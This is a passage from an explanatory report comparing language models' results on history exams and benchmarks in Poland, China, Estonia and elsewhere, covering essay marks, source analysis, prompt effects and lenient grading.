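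The researchers also built HistAgent, which gave GPT-4o tools for reading scanned text, translating, searching archives and analysing images. It answered 28.5% of questions correctly on one attempt, and 36.5% when a correct answer on either of two attempts counted. Better tools thus raised GPT-4o's score by about ten percentage points, so some of its failures must have come from being unable to find or read the evidence, and had little to do with reasoning about it. There are no published scores for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro on HistBench.

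Polish school-leaving exams provide a more recent test of source work. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the official history papers from 2023 to 2025. Each paper has 36 to 39 short questions based on texts, pictures, maps and tables, plus an essay. The models answered every question three times. The marks followed the official guidelines, and an experienced examiner cross-checked them.

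OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored between 92% and 94% on the papers overall, while human candidates averaged 44%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with about 96% each. Most models scored lower on Polish history than on world history, by as much as 10.8 percentage points, which suggests that models can be weaker on a single country's history than on world history.

Models made two common mistakes on the questions they failed. The first was treating a source as a plain description of the world, without considering who wrote it and when. For example, a 2024 question gave two fragments of a chronicle and asked which described later events. Only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the mistake there. The second was putting events in the wrong order or period. A 2025 question asked which of three documents was created first. Models recognized the documents but often got their order wrong, and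 GPT-5.4 earned a point in only one of its three attempts.

These faults could also weaken an essay, because a model that gets the order of events wrong can produce a confident explanation that reverses cause and effect. But Trzoss and colleagues found the faults in short answers about supplied sources, and the graders' reported comment on ChatGPT's essays doesn't mention chronology.

### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on Chinese history

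The closest parallel to LifePrompt's result comes from China. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the two models whose world history marks LifePrompt published. Historians wrote 400 questions about the imperial examination, the system that selected China's officials for more than 1,300 years. Of these, 360 required models to define terms, set out facts or reason about history, and 40 required essays in the style of an imperial candidate.

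The historians also wrote 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 for each question. Criteria for facts were worth three points, and criteria for reasoning from evidence were worth four. Answers lost points for errors, including five for an invented source. An answer's score is its net points as a percentage of the points available, with a minimum of zero. If a question had 80 points available, an answer that earned 16 and invented one source would score 11 out of 80, or about 14%.

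GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 14.1% on the 360 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 26.7%. This makes it less likely that bad luck alone explains why ChatGPT did worse than Gemini in LifePrompt's test, because an average over hundreds of answers depends little on any one attempt.

The detailed results, however, suggest a different weakness from the one the Kawaijuku graders reportedly described. The table gives the share of criteria each model met, and the Gemini figures are for the version with extended reasoning.

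| Ability | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Defining concepts | 32% | 51% |
| Organising facts | 13% | 24% |
| Comparing periods or places | 10% | 26% |
| Reasoning from evidence | 21% | 25% |
| Evaluating significance | 26% | 44% |
| Combining scholars' views | 8% | 12% |

GPT-5.2 came close to Gemini in reasoning from evidence but met only about half as many criteria for facts. If the same happened on the Tokyo exam, ChatGPT's essays may have left out much of the content the graders wanted, as well as failing to connect what they included. This test's questions were far more specialised than a school exam's, though, so GPT-5.2 may have known the relevant facts in world history but not in this field.

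Length may also have helped Gemini. A longer answer has more chances to meet 27 criteria, and Gao and colleagues set no general length limit on the 360 questions. A tendency to write short answers would have lowered GPT-5.2's score on these questions, but it would have mattered less on an exam with a limit of a few hundred characters.

A model marked the answers, which is another reason for caution. Gao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with historians on 50 answers and chose DeepSeek-R1, whose scores had a good but far from perfect average correlation of 0.77 with the historians'. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the models tested and finished near the top.

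Models trained on large amounts of Chinese text generally did well, so some of the differences may reflect training data rather than skill in history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.0%, slightly below GPT-5.2, although a different Claude model got the highest Japanese history score in LifePrompt's test.

### Whether more reasoning or a better prompt helped

*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning models, describes history as largely untested and finds no systematic comparison of answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Gao and colleagues' experiments partly fill this gap. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 11.1% to 14.1% but made almost no difference to the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2.

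Different instructions had a larger effect on GPT-5.2 Thinking.

| Instruction | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 14.1% | 26.7% |
| Reason step by step | 17.0% | 26.3% |
| Answer as a senior historian | 19.4% | 32.6% |
| Cover what, why, when, who, where and how | 19.9% | 31.1% |

The last instruction was to include causes, background and motives, and it raised GPT-5.2's score by about 40%. This is the closest published test to having ChatGPT explain each development in its Tokyo essays, but the instruction also covered dates, people and places, so the gain may have come from extra facts instead of better explanations. Even with this instruction, GPT-5.2 scored lower than Gemini did with the standard prompt.

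About 20 historians, a mix of professors and doctoral students, averaged 29% on the same questions without reference works and 61% with them. The leading models averaged about 34%. A score of 14% on this test is therefore poor, but it would not be disastrous for a person working from memory, and it isn't equivalent to 14% on a school exam.

### Near-perfect essays in Poland

GPT-5.4's essays on the Polish test earned almost full marks. Human candidates choose one of three topics and write at least 600 words. Trzoss and colleagues had every model write three essays on each topic, so each average below covers nine essays.

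| Model | 2023, out of 15 | 2024, out of 15 | 2025, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.33 | 13.67 | 13.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.89 | 14.67 | 15.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.89 | 14.89 | 15.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.67 | 15.00 | 14.89 |

GPT-5.4 averaged 99% over 27 essays, compared with ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking's 25% on the Tokyo paper. The later model may be better at history essays, but the exams are too different to tell from the marks. Even GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that predates ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, averaged about 90% in Poland.

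Length is one important difference. A model can meet a 600-word minimum by adding facts and explanations until it has covered everything. The University of Tokyo's usual maximum is less than half that length, so candidates have to decide what to leave out. A model that writes excellent long essays may still struggle to fit an argument into that space.

Under the marking guidelines, candidates should have rejected or only partly accepted the claims in some of the Polish topics, such as the claim that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the 17th century. GPT-5.4 agreed with such claims in 67% of its attempts, the highest rate of any model. It correctly argued against them in only 11% and partly disagreed in the rest. All the percentages are multiples of one-ninth, so each model probably wrote only nine essays of this kind.

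Agreeing with a false claim barely lowered an essay's score. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right side. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the exam rewards fluent writing over historical thinking. A candidate who wrongly ranks the causes of Poland's decline has made a serious error of causal judgement, even if every paragraph explains its own events well. Under a stricter marking scheme, GPT-5.4 could have received a much lower score for the same essays.

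GPT-5.4's marks in Poland barely changed between topics and attempts, which might suggest that ChatGPT's low score in Tokyo was not just one unlucky attempt. But a lenient marking scheme would hide much of the variation, because essays of very different quality can all earn 15 out of 15.

### Essays without comparable marks

Many evaluations use a model to mark essays because it is cheap, but the marks can be badly inflated. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 Estonian school-leaving essays and then marked them using a deliberately harsh prompt. It gave 19 of them the full 27 points and the other one 26. With the same prompt, real students' essays averaged 18.2, compared with 13.95 from human graders. Across 764 essays, the human graders gave full marks only nine times, and no essay got full marks from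 both graders.

No human graded the machine-written essays, so their high scores from GPT-4.1 could reflect very good writing, lenient grading, or both. The test also covered general essay writing, not history.

University history teachers have examined model-written essays more often than they have published marks for them. In a course described in the Historical Association's *Using Large Learning Models in the History Classroom*, students had a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, write a 500-word essay and then wrote a 1,500-word critique of it. The article describes the essays as detailed and of reasonable quality, but the lecturer graded only the critiques. *Piloting responsible and effective use of generative AI in undergraduate History Teaching* (Clayton, Altink and Wilson, 2025) describes a teaching project, not a marking study, in which students at the University of York used AI to answer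 a seminar question. The exercise made them aware of AI's shortcomings.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had teachers mark recent models' essays for Advanced Placement history, an American school exam, or for A-level history, its closest English equivalent. The Polish study is the strongest evidence on human-checked marks for history essays, but its marking guidelines were too lenient to separate the best models.

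### Whether weak causal argument recurs

Gao and colleagues found that models could reach conclusions but often lacked a complete chain of evidence and a correct timeline, which weakened their arguments. ChatGPT's Tokyo essays had a similar fault. In one example, models explaining a stage of the imperial examination confused its name under later dynasties with the name of an earlier equivalent. An argument about how the exam changed would fail if it treated the two as interchangeable.

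But other faults were at least as prominent. Models left out specific details that the historians wanted, and even the best met fewer than a quarter of the criteria for combining different scholars' views. In Poland, the main problems reported were misreading sources, muddling chronology and agreeing with false claims. None of these studies counted missing causal links separately, so they can't show how common that fault is or whether GPT-5.2 was especially prone to it.

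Students make the same mistake. In a report on a question about the causes of the First World War, examiners at AQA, one of England's exam boards, noted that students often claimed a cause had created tension or humiliation without explaining how it led to war. They called this a recurring weakness, even though correcting it required very little extra writing. A model trained on large amounts of ordinary historical writing would have been exposed to many incomplete explanations like these, but it is unknown whether that is why ChatGPT's essays had weak links.

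### Models newer than GPT-5.2

GPT-5.4 is the only OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.2 with published marks for history essays. In Polish tests, it met one national exam board's guidelines almost perfectly, but those results don't predict its mark on the University of Tokyo's paper.

GPT-5.5 did less well in a June 2026 test, though the subject was Chinese composition. unwire.hk (2026) reports that a Chinese newspaper gave six models the essay question from Shanghai's university entrance exam, about how technology changes people's imagination as well as the world. Each model wrote one essay from the same prompt, and a former Chinese teacher marked the essays. The criteria included understanding of the question, clear logic, breadth of knowledge and avoidance of empty phrases.

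| Model | Mark |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66 |
| Kimi | 63 |
| Doubao | 61 |
| Qwen | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 |

Shanghai normally marks this essay out of 70, so GPT-5.5's 53 was a respectable mark even though it came last. With only one essay per model and one teacher marking, a gap of a few points means little, but a 13-point gap is harder to dismiss. The report doesn't break the marks down by criterion, so GPT-5.5 could have lost points for its logic, its style or both.

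OpenAI models have done much worse than Google models on written answers once in Japanese and twice in Chinese, but the two companies' models wrote equally good essays in Polish. OpenAI's models may be weaker at formal writing in East Asian languages, which would help explain why ChatGPT did so much worse than Gemini on the Tokyo exam. But three tests with different models, subjects and marking methods are too few to establish this.

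The only history-related results for the newest models are for processing documents. RISE, a digital research service at the University of Basel, measures how accurately models extract authors, dates and other publication details from scanned historical pages. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 82.8 and GPT-6 Astra 82.7. Two recent runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 78.7 and 31.6. Unless the settings differed, this shows that a single run can be misleading even on a fairly mechanical task.

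Extracting an author's name from a title page doesn't require historical argument. No published test appears to have measured how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 writes history essays, and neither model has a mark for the 2026 Tokyo paper.
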